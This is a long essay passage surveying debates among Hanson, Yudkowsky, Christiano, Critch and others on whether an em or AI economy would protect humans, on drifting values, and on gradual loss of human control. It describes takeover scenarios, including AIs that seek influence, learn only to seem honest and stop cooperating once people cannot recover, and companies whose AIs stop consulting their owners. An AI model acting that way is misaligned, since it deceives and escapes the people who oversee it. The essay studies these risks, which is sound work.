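Both sides of the debate cited historical examples, but these support different conclusions. Shulman wrote that most genocides of the previous hundred years had involved the murder and robbery of an unusually prosperous minority, citing *World on Fire* by the law professor Amy Chua. Humans in an em economy would be a far richer and smaller minority than any of these groups. However, Shulman's claim does not establish how often prosperous minorities suffer such violence, because it does not count those that live in peace.

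These cases still matter because a government can use the law to take one group's property while keeping much of the ordinary law working for everyone else. In the 1930s, the German government used decrees and official procedures to strip Jewish people of their businesses and homes, while courts and land registries continued to serve other owners.

The dispossession of indigenous peoples fits Yudkowsky's argument even more closely. European settlers in North America and Australia took most of the indigenous peoples' land while building secure property law for themselves. In *Johnson v. M'Intosh* (1823), the US Supreme Court refused to recognise private purchases of land directly from Native Americans. This made the settlers' land titles more certain, because it left the government as the only source of valid ones. Hanson could reply that settlers and indigenous peoples lived mostly apart,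 which is when he expected violence. But then humans are safe only if they remain integrated with the machines, and his own description of em cities makes that integration doubtful.

Pensioners are a much more encouraging example. They produce little, and younger people could easily overpower them, yet most rich countries support them for decades. This is partly because workers have parents and expect to grow old themselves, and partly because old people vote in large numbers. Ems would not expect to become biological humans, so the comparison works only if they put humans and retired ems in the same category. If a government ran a single system for both, it would be harder to rob one group without frightening the other.

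Landowners may be the closest parallel, because they also lived off their property while others did the work. Britain's great landowners gradually lost their political power as industry grew, but many kept large estates. Japan's landlords lost much more. In the late 1940s, during the American occupation, the Japanese government bought most of the land that landlords rented out and resold it to the tenants. High inflation made the payments to landlords almost worthless. Property law survived, and the economy later grew very quickly. This shows that a state can take most of what an unproductive class owns without making other owners too frightened to invest. The landlords were not killed, however, and many could keep a small plot.

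Hanson also pointed out that war had become rarer. Miller replied that it was rare because it was seldom profitable, and that more than a third of men among the Yanomamö, an Amazonian people, died in warfare. Hanson agreed that war is sometimes profitable but said the question was whether it would be in the em scenario. If human labour is worthless and human property is valuable, a war that humans could not win would harm the machines less than most wars harm the people who start them.

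### How much would humans keep?

Hanson expected machines to honour some human claims but not all. His post *Two Visions of Heritage* (9 December 2008) described present-day people living on as "ancients" at the margins of a much richer world. He thought that rules granting most of the world's income to a few ancients would fail because nobody would enforce them. Even today, he wrote, one could imagine a few companies owning every word and charging people to speak, but no society would tolerate it. He expected more limited rights, such as rights to land or sunlight, to survive because they would help keep the peace. These rights would give even unproductive ancients a tiny share of future income, which he thought would be plenty.

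This is very different from Caplan's picture, in which humans own the em economy and are ultimately in charge. It also creates a difficulty for Hanson, because if machines can refuse to honour the largest human claims without weakening their own property rights, they might be able to refuse the smaller ones too. Yudkowsky asked him to explain, step by step, how a poor majority of AIs would reject the old legal system and replace it. Hanson said he would consider writing a post about rebellion against such legacies.

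The last small part of human property might not be worth taking. As the human share falls, machines gain less from confiscating it, but the precedent could be just as dangerous. They might therefore cancel a claim to half the world's income but leave alone a claim to a thousandth of it. This would fit what happened to Japan's landlords, but it assumes that some machines still worry about the precedent.

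A tiny share of output could be plenty for humans. If the economy doubled every month for two years, it would grow almost 17 million-fold. If output started at $100 trillion a year, one-millionth of the new total would give eight billion people about $210,000 each a year.

Whether they could live on that would depend on the price of food. If landowners receive 10 percent of the world's income and humans need a tenth of the land to feed themselves, renting it at average rates would take 1 percent of all income, which is ten thousand times more than one-millionth. Farmland would be much cheaper far from em cities, and people who owned their fields would not have to rent them. A right to enough land or sunlight to grow food would therefore protect humans better than a small sum of money.

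Shulman had also raised the danger that ems could impoverish humans through taxation, perhaps without breaking any law. Modern societies often tax the rich to help the poor. If a government divided income equally between humans and ems, each human would get about as much as an em needs. This might not buy enough food, because keeping a person alive could cost far more than running an em. Ems could sincerely believe that such a policy was fair and vote for it. They would have much less reason to fear the precedent than if they had robbed humans, since governments redistribute income all the time without destroying property law. Hanson's argument therefore gives humans some reason to expect protection from theft, but very little reason to expect protection from taxation by an em majority.

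### Taxing robot companies

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, proposed in his 1999 book *Robot* that governments should tax fully automated companies and pay the money to people as a pension. He suggested adapting the United States' Social Security system, which taxes workers to support the retired, by gradually replacing workers' contributions with taxes on robot industries and lowering the retirement age, eventually to birth. He also wanted the machines that ran the companies to be built to obey the law.

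Moravec's scheme would help people who own nothing, who in Hanson's forecast would depend on insurance, charity or the state. It would also take a smaller share of output as the economy grew. A pension of $20,000 a year for eight billion people would cost $160 trillion a year, more than the output of a $100 trillion economy. In Hanson's 1998 example, output grows 90-fold in ten years, after which the same pension would take about 2 percent of it.

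In 1994 Hanson also thought taxing ems to compensate people who lost out would be better than banning ems. But he noted that, if each copy is counted separately, this would tax the poor to support the relatively rich, and he warned that especially heavy taxes could provoke a revolt. A 2 percent tax on company profits and other income would be much easier to defend than a large tax on ems' wages, particularly if retired ems also received the pension.

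Hanson's scheme depends on machines honouring human owners' old property claims, whereas Moravec's depends on a government continuing to collect the tax that supports human pensioners. If ems or AIs could vote, they could abolish the tax at the next election. If they could not, the government would have to enforce a separate legal status for the machines that ran the economy, and rely on their designers having built them to accept it.

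## Is a future without human dominance a bad one?

People who accept Hanson's forecast can still disagree about whether it is good, because they want different things from the future. Some mainly want the people alive today to live well. Others want humans to keep making the big decisions. Still others care most about whether the minds of the distant future, human or not, will have lives worth living. An em economy could give living humans a comfortable retirement, take the big decisions away from them, and fill the world with minds whose lives might be very good or not worth living.

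### Two visions of heritage

Near the end of his 2008 exchange with Yudkowsky, Hanson wrote a post called *Two Visions of Heritage* to try to find the root of their disagreement. He saw humanity's heritage as a stock of innovations, from the design of cells, bodies and minds to the habits of hunters, farmers and industrial workers. The stock includes values as well as skills, and he thought competition had produced most of it. Each era adds to it and relies less on the older parts. Farmers gave up most of the habits of hunters, and ems would give up biological brains but keep most of what human minds contain. Hanson expected values to go on changing, as they always have, and thought the main duty of the living was to avoid disasters that would destroy the stock.

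Hanson contrasted this with a story he attributed to Yudkowsky, in which a small team of geniuses builds an AI that takes over the world and forever loves whatever the team told it to love. Yudkowsky did not accept this description of his views, but he was puzzled that Hanson seemed so calm about changing values. He reasoned that if very few future agents want what you want, you should expect them to produce very little of it. Hanson therefore had to name something good that would come about even though almost nobody valued it. Otherwise, Yudkowsky argued, Hanson was describing "a universe empty of value", and people should take almost any risk to prevent it.

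Hanson gives ems who are only mildly upset at dying as an example of a change he could accept. The example doesn't show which changes he would reject, or what would still be good after many such changes. He could instead have questioned Yudkowsky's premise, because the first ems would be copies of human brains and so would love their friends and enjoy jokes for the same reasons people do. But Yudkowsky's question is much harder to answer for ems who have been through centuries of competition, or for AIs that were not copied from human brains.

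Another of Hanson's posts, *Which Of Your Origins Are You?*, helps to explain why he and Yudkowsky reacted so differently. Hanson describes two extreme ways of deciding which values are really yours. You could endorse every accident that shaped you, or you could see yourself as a product of natural selection whose core aim is to keep winning, and treat anything that won't help your descendants survive as an error. *Disentangling Our Terminal and Instrumental Values* quotes this passage and concludes that Yudkowsky's values are harder to satisfy than Hanson's, but not wrong. Someone who mainly wants descendants can be relaxed about how they turn out, while someone who wants them to share today's ideas of friendship, fairness and fun has much more to lose.

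In *The Age of Em*, Hanson wrote that readers' core values might require them to try to prevent the em era. But he advised them first to imagine it as its typical residents would see it, including what those residents would criticise about the present. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander quoted this advice in his *Book Review* (2016) and agreed that people's traditionalist ancestors would be horrified by the modern world. But he thought that people who cheerfully approve of all future values are usually picturing slightly more progressive versions of their own. He recalled readers' fury at a science fiction writer who had imagined an otherwise pleasant future in which rape was legal and people regarded objections to it as bigotry.

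Alexander gave Hanson credit for describing a future that would upset even people who say they don't mind changing values, though he was not sure whether Hanson deserved credit for not being upset himself. Alexander said his own values might be provincial and arbitrary, but he would still make any sacrifice to defend them.

### Are machines our descendants?

After ChatGPT made human-level AI seem much closer, Hanson extended his argument about changing values to AI in general. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, a 2023 post, he argued that the future was never going to be "aligned" with present values, even without AI. Culture shapes people deeply, and cultures have changed roughly as fast as technology and the economy. Hanson expected that rate of change to rise more than fiftyfold within about a century. At fifty times today's rate, someone with forty years left to live would see two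 thousand years' worth of cultural change. They would have to share the world with more powerful descendants whose values they might find appalling.

Later that year, in the Quillette essay *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), Hanson wrote that future AIs are "literally our descendants". He argued that evolution made people wary of strange and powerful rivals living alongside them but indulgent towards their descendants, however strange. In his view, people who fear AI are making "a huge evolutionary mistake" by treating a descendant as a rival.

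Hanson defended his use of the word "descendants" in *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*. He wrote that in the general theory of Darwinian selection, a thing's descendants are later things that resemble it because it caused them to, and that tend to produce more of the same. DNA is only one way for this to happen. A novel that inspires similar novels has descendants. A pebble that knocks other pebbles down a slope also has them in a trivial sense, although that line soon dies out. Hanson thought advanced AIs would be especially valuable descendants because they absorb almost as much of human culture as they can and could keep spreading indefinitely.

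A reader replied that few evolutionary biologists would stretch the word "descendant" so far, and that Hanson had not explained why anyone should care about such descendants. People love their children because of instincts and traditions that concern biological children, and a broader definition does not transfer that love to software. I. J. Good's intelligent machines might fit the definition and still mean nothing to the people they replaced. Hanson's appeal to evolution doesn't solve this problem, because natural selection disfavours contraception too, and most people who use it do not think they are making a mistake.

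Hanson's argument works better as a case for consistency. People who would tolerate biological descendants with very strange values need a reason to treat artificial ones differently. Hanson reported that most people who answered his questions on Twitter worried far more about AIs than about future humans. They presumed that humans would share more of their values, but could say little about why.

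Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares offered a reason in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In Hanson's summary (*If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, 2025), they argue that knowing how evolution or training shaped a mind does little to help predict what it will want once it has new options. Evolution gave people a taste for sugar, for example, but they then invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides no energy. They conclude that a powerful AI will probably want strange things and will kill people to get them. They also think it is unlikely to be happy, because minds capable of joy are rare among possible minds.

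Hanson objected that this reasoning would condemn any descendants whom selection or training had changed, including biological ones. He thought joy was probably common. He also doubted that what a mind will want can't be predicted at all from its training. And he doubted that people can influence AIs only at the very beginning, since people might keep rewarding good behaviour and reacting to bad for a long time.

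Readers of a copy of Hanson's post disagreed about how predictable values are. Falk Lieder argued that the taste for sucralose was predictable, because evolution built a crude sugar detector that a similar substance was bound to set off. Erich Grunewald answered that nobody could have predicted poetry, chess or monasticism in this way, which suggests that a mind's wants are hard to predict from how it evolved.

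The disagreement is largely about how far values can drift. Human cultures differ widely, but the people in all of them have much the same brains and emotions. Hanson thought culture made people nearly as pliable as AIs, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares expected AIs to be far stranger than any human society. Ems would have human brains as well as human culture, so the argument that machines are descendants is strongest for them. Hanson wrote in *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), another Quillette essay, that ems would reduce many fears about AI for people who, like him, see ems as far more human than other AIs.

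Even people who accept some drift may want to protect their deepest values. In a conversation Lantz reproduces in *Tales from the Drift Wars*, the AI researcher Katja Grace told Hanson that she wouldn't mind coming to enjoy different foods, but would mind no longer caring whether she had food she enjoyed. When he asked for a change that worried her, she suggested AIs that only want to make a profit. Hanson answered that people already want to make a profit. But most people want money so they can get or do other things, and Grace was worried about AIs that want only the profit itself.

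Hanson has not softened his view. In *AI is Acceleration*, he wrote that descendants have always changed their values and won most conflicts with their ancestors, yet their ancestors still made great sacrifices for them. Stopping this, he argued, would give ancestors unprecedented power over descendants. He also argued that modern culture outside work is drifting in ways that make it less able to sustain itself, so he does not think keeping human values as they are is a safe alternative. He was still writing on the theme in September 2026, in the *Overcoming Bias* post *Don't Other AIs*.

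### What counts as doom?

In July 2024, Hanson debated the risk of human extinction with Liron Shapira, a technology entrepreneur who shares most of Yudkowsky's fears. In his post announcing the debate, Shapira put his own estimate of the chance of doom at around 50 percent and Hanson's at less than 1 percent. Hanson's figure is low for someone who expects machines to displace humans because it leaves out most of what he expects to happen.

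| If doom means that ... | Hanson's view |
|---|---|
| AI soon kills everyone | less than 1 percent likely |
| humans stop running civilisation | the default outcome |
| future minds reject many present values | the default outcome |
| the future contains little joy | no figure, but he thinks joy is probably common |

Interviewers have described Hanson's forecast very differently. In his introduction to *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, the writer Richard Hanania noted Hanson's prediction that artificial life would eventually conquer the Earth, but still called him much more optimistic than Yudkowsky, partly because the conquest might not happen in our lifetimes and partly because the conquerors would at first have something in common with us. Another interviewer chose the title *AI Is Probably the End of Humanity (and Why That's OK)*.

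Shapira and Hanson had talked past each other in much the same way in 2023, when Shapira was worried about everyone dying and Hanson was describing life among machines for those who had survived. Hanson (2023) restated his position in *AI risk, again*, writing that some organisations run by AIs would suffer something like a coup, but that if each was a small part of the world, "bio humans as a whole would do fine". Shapira replied in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* that if such a world ever existed, his own most important predictions would already have failed.

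*Varieties of Doom*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that "doom" covers at least seven outcomes, including people feeling hopelessly inferior to machines, missing out on a hoped-for immortality, and dying in a war with a new intelligent species. Its author rates a future in which humanlike AIs kill humanity and then settle the universe at about 70 percent of the value of one in which humans settle it. The killing would still be an atrocity, but the author thinks this future would be far better than one in which an AI turns everything into meaningless squiggles, although both would count as extinction.

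Some outcomes also fall between extinction and doing fine. According to the essay, the United States had about 26.5 million horses around 1920 and 6.7 million in 2023, long after cars and tractors had taken over their work. If human numbers fell by the same proportion, about two billion people would remain.

The question is clearer if we ask separately whether living humans do well, whether humans stay in charge, and whether the future holds much of value. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) similarly distinguishes surviving from flourishing. He argues that a future could avoid catastrophe and still fall far short of what was possible.

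### Would living humans do well?

In the em scenario, people with property could do extremely well if the law continued to protect them. In his first Quillette essay of 2023, Hanson acknowledged that almost everyone today owns little of what an AI economy would need, such as computer hardware, energy and land. He made his earlier advice about insurance more specific, proposing a policy backed by a worldwide portfolio of these assets that would pay out only if AI suddenly took most jobs.

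He also admitted that a peaceful retirement for older minds was "far from assured" in a world that changed as much in a decade as ours does in a thousand years. Caplan argued in *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* that if ems are psychologically human, even a small risk of conflict in each em generation adds up quickly for humans. Suppose a generation lasts 25 years as ems experience it and carries a 1 percent risk of war with humans. At a thousand times human speed, 80 generations would pass in two years, and the total risk would be about 55 percent.

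When the sociologist Steve Fuller suggested that ems might come to treat humans as people treat other primates, Hanson replied that this could eventually happen. But he thought humans should worry mainly that the em era might last only a year or two before an even faster one began. If so, his forecast would cover about a twentieth of the remaining life of a 40-year-old who expects to live to 80.

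### Would it matter if humans were not in charge?

Humans would not in practice stay in charge of an em economy, even if they owned most of it at first. Hanson noted in Quillette that many critics find this unacceptable even if AIs earn their positions fairly, under the rules that now decide which humans run things. He compared humans to retirees, who live under the same laws and use the same banks as younger people but leave them the work and most of the decisions.

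How much the loss of human dominance matters depends on why people want control. If they want it for protection, losing it is bad only as far as it endangers their lives and property. Others think a species should decide its own future, and for them even a safe and luxurious retirement would be a serious loss. *Varieties of Doom* describes people living under a wise and generous machine that is better than they are at everything, with nothing to do but dwell on their inferiority. Hanson thought finding meaning without work would be "a nice problem to have", since rich elites have often found it in sport, art and study. But those elites were usually at the top of their societies, and humans in an em economy would not be.

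### Would the future hold much of value?

If ems are conscious, nearly all the experience in an em world would be theirs. A trillion ems running at a thousand times human speed would live through 125,000 times as many years as eight billion humans in the same period. If em lives are good, they could easily outweigh everything humans lose, but if ems feel nothing, nearly all of that world's activity would happen without anyone experiencing it.

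Caplan doubted that "mere simulations" such as ems would be conscious, and thought that if they were, their lives would be hard, if not hellish. He still called Hanson's scenario very bright, because he judged it mainly by what happened to biological humans. He would be relieved if ems were unconscious, since nobody would suffer while humans got rich, but someone who hopes that ems will carry on the human story would consider their lack of consciousness a disaster.

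Bostrom worried that competition might eliminate consciousness even if the first uploaded minds had it. His 2004 paper *The Future of Human Evolution* describes a scenario in which these minds hand over more and more of their thinking to specialised software, much as people leave arithmetic to calculators. If the software is better at each task, the most successful competitors might end up as bundles of efficient modules without consciousness. Bostrom called such a society "a Disneyland without children" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

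The 2004 paper also describes a future in which minds remain conscious but lose most of what makes life enjoyable. Humour, music, dancing and play may have survived in human evolution partly because they are hard to fake, and so show others that a person is healthy and clever. Minds whose abilities could be inspected directly would not need such displays, and those that stopped spending time on them could outcompete the rest.

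Alexander reached a similar conclusion by imagining a single company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the world, its workers want to feed their families, and its chief executive wants a yacht. The company replaces them all with cheaper software. Banks run by algorithms replace the shareholders, and the batteries go into trucks that carry materials to other automated firms. Every step is profitable and the economy keeps growing, but it no longer produces anything for anyone. Alexander called this the Ascended Economy. It is a detailed version of Grace's fear of AIs that pursue only profit.

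Alexander thought ems could lead to a world with almost no interesting difference from one without people. Hanson assumed that engineers could make only small adjustments to em minds, but Alexander argued that small adjustments might be enough. Employers could give ems the equivalent of a stimulant that stopped their minds from wandering, without worrying about side effects on the body. They could also control an em's sense of reward directly, so that it only wanted to do its job. Ems who refused would lose their places to copies of those who agreed.

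Hanson replies that ems who enjoy their work may produce more, and that a world of hard-working people who are glad to be alive is not obviously bad. He also expected the em era to last only a year or two, which would limit how far selection could go, although a typical em would experience that time as a thousand years or more. He was less reassuring about consciousness. He wrote in *AI is Acceleration* that people know almost nothing about which physical systems are conscious, so any change to bodies or brains carries some risk of ending consciousness, and AI might bring many such changes quickly.

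Peaceful trade between humans and machines would not show that they wanted the same future. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* points out that people with very different outlooks now agree on the value of health, wealth and autonomy partly because these are useful for almost any purpose. They may agree much less about what to do with them.

Bostrom argued that, under some conditions, only worldwide coordination could stop competition from eliminating everything people care about. This would require something like a singleton, which Hanson considered a serious danger in itself. In a 2012 comment on *Intelligence Explosion*, a paper about advanced AI, Hanson compared efforts to fix the values of all future minds to extreme brainwashing of children and called them "value totalitarianism", but he admitted that this approach deserved to be among the options. One reply to his comment was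 that human generations may differ in their values, but descendants have not usually had both the power and the desire to exterminate their ancestors.

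## Does gradual, widely shared progress make AI safe?

Gradual, widely shared progress would make AI safer than a local intelligence explosion would, but not safe. It should stop one project from overpowering everyone else before they can react. It does much less to stop people from slowly losing their jobs, their political influence and their ability to manage without machines, because none of these losses requires one project to get far ahead.

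The argument that gradual progress is safe progress has three steps:

1. An AI can cause a global catastrophe only if it becomes stronger than everyone who might stop it.
2. If progress comes in small steps and spreads widely, no AI gets that far ahead.
3. The usual ways of controlling powerful organisations will therefore keep working.

Hanson came close to this argument in 2017, while revising *The Age of Em* for paperback. He compared AIs to firms, cities and nations. Most of these are more powerful than any individual, and in a sense smarter, yet law, competition, social norms and politics keep them largely under control. These controls work without outsiders needing to know how each one manages its staff. Hanson saw no clear reason why the same methods should fail with AIs, unless a single AI might suddenly outgrow the world.

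Hanson did not claim that they always succeed. He mentioned wars, revolutions, theft and lies, and noted that each generation loses control of the world to the next. He concluded that only the chance of a local explosion, or a wish to keep all future generations under the tight control of the present one, could justify paying for large efforts so early. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, from 2019, he argued that people would know more about the problem later, and that money spent on it now could not go to anything else. He also expected concrete signs of trouble before it was too late.

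### What more time is good for

Suppose a thousand firms hand their accounts to AI software, and at one of them the software starts paying false invoices. The firm loses money, its auditors find the fault, and the supplier corrects it for everyone else. Rival suppliers have reason to publicise the failure, and lawmakers have time to decide who should pay for it. Gradual progress makes all of this possible. If one system had taken over the whole economy in a weekend, its first serious fault might have done too much damage to recover from.

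Now suppose the software works perfectly. Firms that keep their accountants have higher costs, so every firm dismisses them. Universities stop teaching accountancy, and fifteen years later hardly anyone can check the books. Accountants can no longer threaten to strike, and a firm that dislikes its software can only switch to other software. Nothing has gone wrong to warn anyone, and no firm could have prevented this by keeping its own accountants. Trial and error works for faults that people can see, survive and have a reason to correct. Competitive pressure, lost bargaining power and dependence on machines may produce no such faults until they are hard to reverse.

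Gradual change can also be very fast. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argued that progress would probably be spread across the economy, because before anyone builds a powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse version that already transforms the world. He defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. The European Union's AI Act took more than three years to go from proposal to law. During a four-year doubling, world output would grow by about three-quarters in that time. Hanson's em economy would double 36 times in three years.

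### Losing control without an explosion

Christiano did not think gradual progress would remove the danger. In *What failure looks like* (2019), he described two ways people could lose control without any single AI taking over.

Christiano's first scenario begins with the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are not. A campaigner who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and see which ones work. Trial and error is much less useful for helping Bob decide whether he should vote for Alice, since no quick test shows whether he decided well. Machine learning tries huge numbers of strategies and keeps those that score best, so Christiano expected it to help far more with easily measured goals.

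Over time, the measures diverge from the real goals. Companies raise their profits by manipulating customers and regulators. Police forces reduce complaints by hiding their failures. Investors own shares in ever more profitable companies, but when they try to use their money to change the world, their advisers only persuade them that they have succeeded. At first people notice such problems and choose better measures. Eventually the system becomes too complex to correct without AI, which is itself pursuing something measurable. People may still be getting richer, so experts disagree about whether anything is wrong.

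In Christiano's other scenario, training produces some AIs that seek influence for its own sake. These AIs score well because good scores bring them influence, and rewarding them for seeming honest only teaches them to seem honest. They remain useful as long as people can replace them. Then a war or a major cyberattack causes several automated systems to fail, which causes others to fail. If society can no longer recover from so many failures at once, the influence-seeking AIs have nothing more to gain from cooperating.

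Christiano expected some warnings, such as an automated company that takes its customers' money and disappears. But he thought that people who were good at fixing small failures might never see a medium-sized one, and so might never agree to expensive precautions. He did not think disaster was certain, and in a podcast interview with Filan (2021) he estimated that failing to make AIs do what people intend makes the future 10 to 20 percent worse in expectation. This is an average, so it could reflect a fairly small chance of losing almost everything.

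Garfinkel objected to the first scenario on historical grounds. Since the Industrial Revolution, people have increasingly relied on metrics and pursued them harder, and life has mostly got better. This is a good reason to doubt that imperfect metrics alone lead to disaster. But people could usually judge the results for themselves during that period, and Christiano was describing a time when they no longer can.

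Ems should be better than other AIs at understanding what people really want, since they would remember being people. But competition would still favour the em families best at gaining influence. Christiano's investors are in much the same position as Caplan's human shareholders, who own the em economy but may not be able to control it.

### Do smarter agents serve people worse?

Hanson replied to Christiano the following month in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019). He argued that Christiano's scenarios did not fit what economists knew about agents, much as he had earlier told Yudkowsky that a local explosion did not fit what they knew about growth. In economics, an agent acts on behalf of someone else, the principal, as a lawyer does for a client. Agents usually know things that their principals do not, and can use this to earn more than the job would otherwise pay. Economists call this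 extra income an agency rent.

A simple textbook model shows where the rent comes from. An agent can work hard, at a cost to herself of $10,000, or hardly work at all. The principal sees only whether the project succeeds, and cannot fine her if it fails. It succeeds with probability *p* if she works hard and *q* if she does not. To make hard work worth her while, the principal has to promise a bonus for success of at least

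cost of effort / (*p* − *q*)

If *p* is 80 percent and *q* is 40 percent, the bonus must be $25,000. She then earns $20,000 on average, which is $10,000 more than her effort costs her.

Economists' principal-agent models usually assume that agents reason perfectly, yet still find that agents earn modest rents. Hanson concluded that greater intelligence does not by itself make agents more troublesome. He expected people's gains and losses to grow roughly in proportion as they delegated more to AI, which would leave them better off. He gave the example of a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, who needs help to manage a fortune or a kingdom, and doubted that more capable helpers would leave the child worse off. He argued that anyone who thought AI was radically different should have to show why.

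Intelligence could still matter indirectly, because *q* rises if an AI can make failed work look successful. If *q* is 70 percent, the bonus has to be $100,000 and the average rent is $70,000. Hanson's list of things that make agents harder to manage includes hidden actions and easy coordination between agents, and both seem likely when many AIs are copies of the same software. He also lists agents being hard to replace, but in that respect AIs should be easier to manage than people. Even a very large rent would not be a catastrophe in this model, because a principal who has to pay $80,000 on average for a project worth $50,000 can choose not to hire anyone. She would lose more than the project only if she suffered some harm that the model leaves out.

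Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, concluded that Christiano's scenarios did involve harm of this kind. They asked him whether he was predicting enormous agency rents. He said he was not, and that ordinary rents would be enough to make AIs collectively rich. He thought humans would probably be richer too, but would have a smaller share of influence over the future and might later come into conflict with the AIs. He compared this to the rise of China, which makes Americans better off in absolute terms unless it leads to conflict.

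Hanson and Christiano disagreed less than they seemed to. Hanson had accepted in his post that AIs might save their earnings and eventually control most capital, but he treated this as a familiar worry, different from Christiano's. In his answer to Carlier and Davidson, Christiano described something very similar as his main concern.

The size of the rents still matters, because AIs that earned none would probably have little influence. Carlier and Davidson noted that rents tend to rise when tasks are complex and hard to monitor, and to fall when many agents compete for the work. They found no research on which effect would be stronger for AI. They also found several reasons why existing models say little about AI risk in general:

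- Economists rarely study principals who are less capable than their agents. After a long search, Carlier and Davidson found only two papers that did.
- Results depend heavily on the details of each model, so a small rent in one setting does not imply a small rent in another.
- Most models assume that courts can enforce contracts, which may not be true if AIs become too powerful to punish.
- Nearly all models assume that the principal knows everything the agent could do, whereas Yudkowsky feared actions that nobody had thought of.

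The economist Daniel Garrett gave an example of an unforeseen action. A principal rewards an AI for cutting carbon dioxide, assuming that it will capture and store the gas. If the AI knows a chemical reaction that would also cut carbon dioxide but would kill everyone, she may have given it a reason to kill everyone. Garrett thought economists seldom model such cases because the conclusion follows immediately from the assumptions.

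Hanson was not persuaded, and wrote in the comments that people can accuse any economic theory of relying on unproven assumptions. Real employers often don't know what their employees might do, he argued, so if models that ignore this were missing much, economists would have had good reason to improve them. This reply is strong for ordinary employment but weaker for agents more powerful than the courts, because economists have had few such agents to study.

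Carlier and Davidson suggested looking at guards who killed the rulers they were supposed to protect, and English history has a close match for Hanson's example. In 1483 the twelve-year-old Edward V became king, and his uncle Richard, an experienced soldier and administrator, became Lord Protector. Within three months Richard had taken the throne, and Edward and his younger brother later disappeared. By contrast, Henry VI became king as a baby in 1422, a council of rival nobles governed for him, and he kept his throne until he was 39. His case supports Hanson's view that rivals can keep one another in check, but the nobles also held their lands and titles from the crown, which gave them another reason to protect it.

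By 2026, researchers could study the problem in working AI agents. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) applied the economics and law of agency to software that already browses the web and works as a personal assistant or virtual coworker. He argued that incentives, monitoring and penalties may not work well on agents that make decisions quickly, at large scale, and in ways people cannot interpret. This is part of the argument Hanson asked for, but it addresses how hard agents are to manage and does not establish that the losses would be catastrophic.

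### Competition with nobody in charge

The AI researcher Andrew Critch went further than Christiano. His *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) describes several scenarios in which humanity dies out even though no single person, company or AI is responsible.

In the main story, software firms sell an AI assistant that helps managers make profitable decisions. Managers soon let it do most of their work, and companies that refuse to use it fall behind. The automated companies trade more and more with one another, until they can mine, build and manufacture without outside help. Critch calls this network the Production Web. Its human workers retire on generous terms, and everyone enjoys cheap goods. The cheap goods make it hard to take the companies to court, because cases under American competition law depend mainly on whether consumers are better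 off. People come to depend on the companies for basic needs before they agree that the companies are a threat. The companies gradually use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people, unlike machines, need.

Critch then changed the details. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers. In another, banks and regulators try to keep up, but countries with looser rules grow faster and the others relax theirs. Every version ends the same way. Critch compared this to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. Different people may lead, and anyone who wanders off will catch up, so it can be easier to persuade the whole group to eat somewhere else than to stop one person from going. He concluded that correcting or shutting down one AI, or one company, would not be enough.

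In the comments, Christiano questioned why each company's AI would let its owners run out of oxygen if it did what they wanted. He argued that it could invest as hard as its rivals and still spend the proceeds on its shareholders. Critch answered that company boards would tell their AIs to stop consulting them, because consultation slowed the company down. Every board might prefer that all companies slow down, but none could risk doing so alone. With each decision, the companies would move a little further from what people wanted.

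Both have a point, because paying humans slows a company's growth much less than waiting for them does. Suppose the most successful companies double in size every month. A company that gives 1 percent of its returns to humans and reinvests the rest will be only about 8 percent smaller than its rivals after a year. A company that grows half as fast because it waits for human approval will be 64 times smaller. Competition would leave companies plenty of room to share their returns with humans, as Christiano argued, but very little room for human supervision. Humans could stay rich, but only if companies they no longer supervised kept paying them.

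Slower growth would make supervision much less of a competitive disadvantage. If companies doubled in size every four years, the one that waited for approval would be only about 8 percent smaller than its rivals after a year. But this benefit comes from slow progress, and Hanson forecasts only shared progress.

The Production Web also assumes that companies quickly adopt whatever is most efficient. One reader, who considered Critch's post among the most important on the subject, found this unconvincing because large companies can stay inefficient for a long time and customers may turn against automation.

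Like the companies in Critch's Production Web, Hanson's em cities would trade mostly with one another and have little use for farmland or oxygen. But ems would have human tastes and want at least some of what their economy produced, whereas Critch's companies eventually produce nothing for anyone, as in Alexander's Ascended Economy. In either case, biological humans would depend on enforceable rights to land, air and water.

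### When institutions stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applied similar reasoning to culture and government. It argued that economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well because people deliberately influence them, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems cannot function without human work and thought. The paper argued that this dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever lived without it. AI could end it even if no AI ever sought power.

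In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of output, and about 60 percent of output goes to workers. Most economic activity therefore consists of people making things for other people. If AI does the work, people lose wages and with them much of their influence over what companies produce. This can begin before AI can do the work, because firms and students who expect AI to take over a profession stop investing in the skills that profession requires. The AI then has fewer good human workers to compete with.

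Culture has depended on people too. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them, but AIs that write, recommend and read content could sustain one without human followers. Kulveit and colleagues gave a mostly harmless early example. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes behaved as a moody and manipulative character called Sydney. Users and journalists wrote about it, their writing became training data, and a few lines of instructions could later bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models.

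States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and they need most citizens to obey the law without being forced to. This has given even selfish rulers a reason to educate people and grant them rights. More than four-fifths of US federal revenue comes from personal income and payroll taxes. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies and used machines as police would have much less reason to care whether its citizens were healthy, educated or content.

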